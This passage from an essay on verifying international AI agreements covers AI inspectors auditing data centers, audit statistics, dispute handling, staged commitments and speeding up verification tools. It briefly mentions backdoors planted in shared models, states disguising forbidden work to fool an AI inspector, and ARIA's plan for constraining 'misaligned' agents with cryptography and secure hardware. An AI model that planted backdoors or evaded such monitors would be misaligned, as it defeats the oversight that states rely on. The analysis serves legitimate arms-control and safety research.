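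If each government checks compliance with its own AI, neither has to trust the other's chips or models, or search a shared model for backdoors the other planted. The inspecting state can also keep its model secret, so a state that wants to cheat has no copy to practise against. Satellites gave the superpowers similar independence in verifying earlier arms treaties.

Random audits can also work with an imperfect AI. If 300 audits find nothing, the inspecting state can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the data center's outputs break the rules. If its AI misses 20% of the violations it examines, that limit rises only to about 1.25%. The calculation fails if the cheater knows a disguise that always works. Even 1% of a large data center's output could also include something dangerous.

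Disagreements can arise over what was calculated or over whether it was allowed. If a repeated calculation does not match the fingerprint, more runs may settle the dispute, provided engineers can make AI calculations repeat exactly. If everything matches but the inspecting state's AI judges the work forbidden, the owner's AI will probably disagree whether or not the owner cheated, because the owner chose that AI.

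The design leaves such disputes to the treaty's negotiators. They could appoint a neutral third party with its own computer in the sealed room, or send a team of people to examine the data. Both options bring back a shared referee, but only for disputed cases. At a false alarm rate of 1%, 300 audits a day would produce about three disputes, which a human team might manage, while 10,000 audits would produce about 100.

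The Glass Perimeter is still an early proposal. It would be harder to use during training, when chips constantly exchange data and repeating one step might tie up the whole data center. It also does not address hidden data centers. Harack expects even greater difficulty with AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where detailed rules face severe political obstacles.

### Smaller stakes

A verifier can be less accurate if undetected cheating would do less harm. By the relying state's formula, a state that puts the chance of cheating at 10% can accept a 20% miss rate as long as the harm from undetected cheating would be no more than 45 times its gain from the agreement. If it puts the chance at 50%, the limit is five times its gain.

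*Reversible steps* reduce a state's loss if its partner betrays it, because the state can recover. A state that has destroyed its AI chips may need years to replace them, while one that has only switched them off can restart quickly and loses mainly the time they were off. A reversible step raises the acceptable miss rate only if it reduces the possible loss by more than it reduces the gain. However, a partner that decides to leave the agreement can also restart quickly.

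*Early warning* needs even less verification. Two governments might agree to report dangerous AI incidents without limiting what either may build. If one fails to report an incident, the other is about as well off as it would have been without the agreement, provided it has kept its own precautions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests shared, anonymous reporting channels, which can build trust without revealing highly sensitive information. These channels need little new technology, but they do not stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

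The next step can be a simple limit, such as a cap on how much AI computing power a state may own. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors enforcing such a cap only have to look for undeclared chips and don't need to check what the declared ones are doing. However, the cap restricts harmless work as well as dangerous work.

*Commitments that grow with the record* let states reduce suspicion at each stage before the stakes rise. Suppose a state initially sees a 50% chance that its partner is a cheater who would violate the agreement at every stage, and an independent check after each stage misses 20% of violations. If false alarms are negligible, an honest partner is five times as likely as a cheater to pass a check.

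| Clean stages so far | Remaining suspicion | Highest acceptable loss at the next stage, relative to the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 times |
| 1 | 17% | 25 times |
| 2 | 3.8% | 125 times |
| 3 | 0.8% | 625 times |

After three stages with no detected violations, a verifier that misses one violation in five can support a commitment that would have been far too risky at the start. But this record does not rule out a party that is waiting for higher stakes before it cheats. Governments can reduce this risk by raising the stakes slowly, so that a party would gain less from cheating at any one stage than the remaining stages are worth to it.

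Talks between the United States and China may lead to such arrangements anyway, since Asia Society does not expect the talks to produce a single arms control treaty.

### Deliberate acceleration

As Forethought argues, a small speed-up could let a protective AI tool arrive before the danger it counters. This works only if the existing lag is short, since a six-month speed-up would still leave 18 months of a two-year lag. If layers or smaller stakes made 80% reliability sufficient, the lag would be about 6 to 10 months at the faster pace, and the same speed-up would remove most or all of it.

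Forethought proposes four main ways to speed up useful AI tools, which could apply to treaty verification as follows:

- **Data and tests.** Researchers could collect honest and forged computer logs and build tests that score AI inspectors on them. Developers can then train models against the tests.
- **Supporting software.** Engineers could give a general model the tools and procedures it needs for inspections. This can be worthwhile even if the next model makes the work obsolete.
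- **Computing power.** AI companies and governments could reserve some of it for automated research on verification.
- **Adoption.** Governments could prepare secure hardware, procedures and staff so that they can use an AI inspector as soon as one is good enough.

The last of these is probably the most valuable for treaties, because better AI does not by itself give rivals a machine they both trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists mutually trusted data centers and the tracking of existing chips among the projects that must start early. According to the paper, a government that prioritized verification could have minimal versions of many methods within months and more robust ones within a few years.

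A government or company can start such work alone, while delaying a dangerous capability often requires many developers to agree. But Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives reasons why the gain might be small. Companies may already be building the most useful tools, or may cut their own spending when someone else pays. Later AI may reproduce years of this work with little effort, and new kinds of model may make the work irrelevant. Forethought expects a gain of only weeks or months for some tools, particularly those with obvious commercial value, but many months or even years for others that the market neglects.

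Treaty verification looks neglected, since few customers will pay for it. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Grants for one leading approach, tamper-resistant devices that monitor AI chips, came to $4.1 million in 2024. Extra money is therefore less likely to duplicate commercial work, though some verification tasks depend on negotiations and hardware production, which money can speed up only to a limited extent.

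*Scaling Trust*, a plan from the British government research agency ARIA, proposes prize contests in which AI agents negotiate and try to outwit each other, along with free software tools and basic research. The agency thinks work on coordination can advance even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents, by using cryptography and secure hardware to limit what they can do or to prove what they have done. It considers secure hardware good enough to try now when stakes are low. For higher stakes it prefers cryptography, which offers stronger guarantees but is practical today only for small calculations or for users who can accept long delays and high costs.
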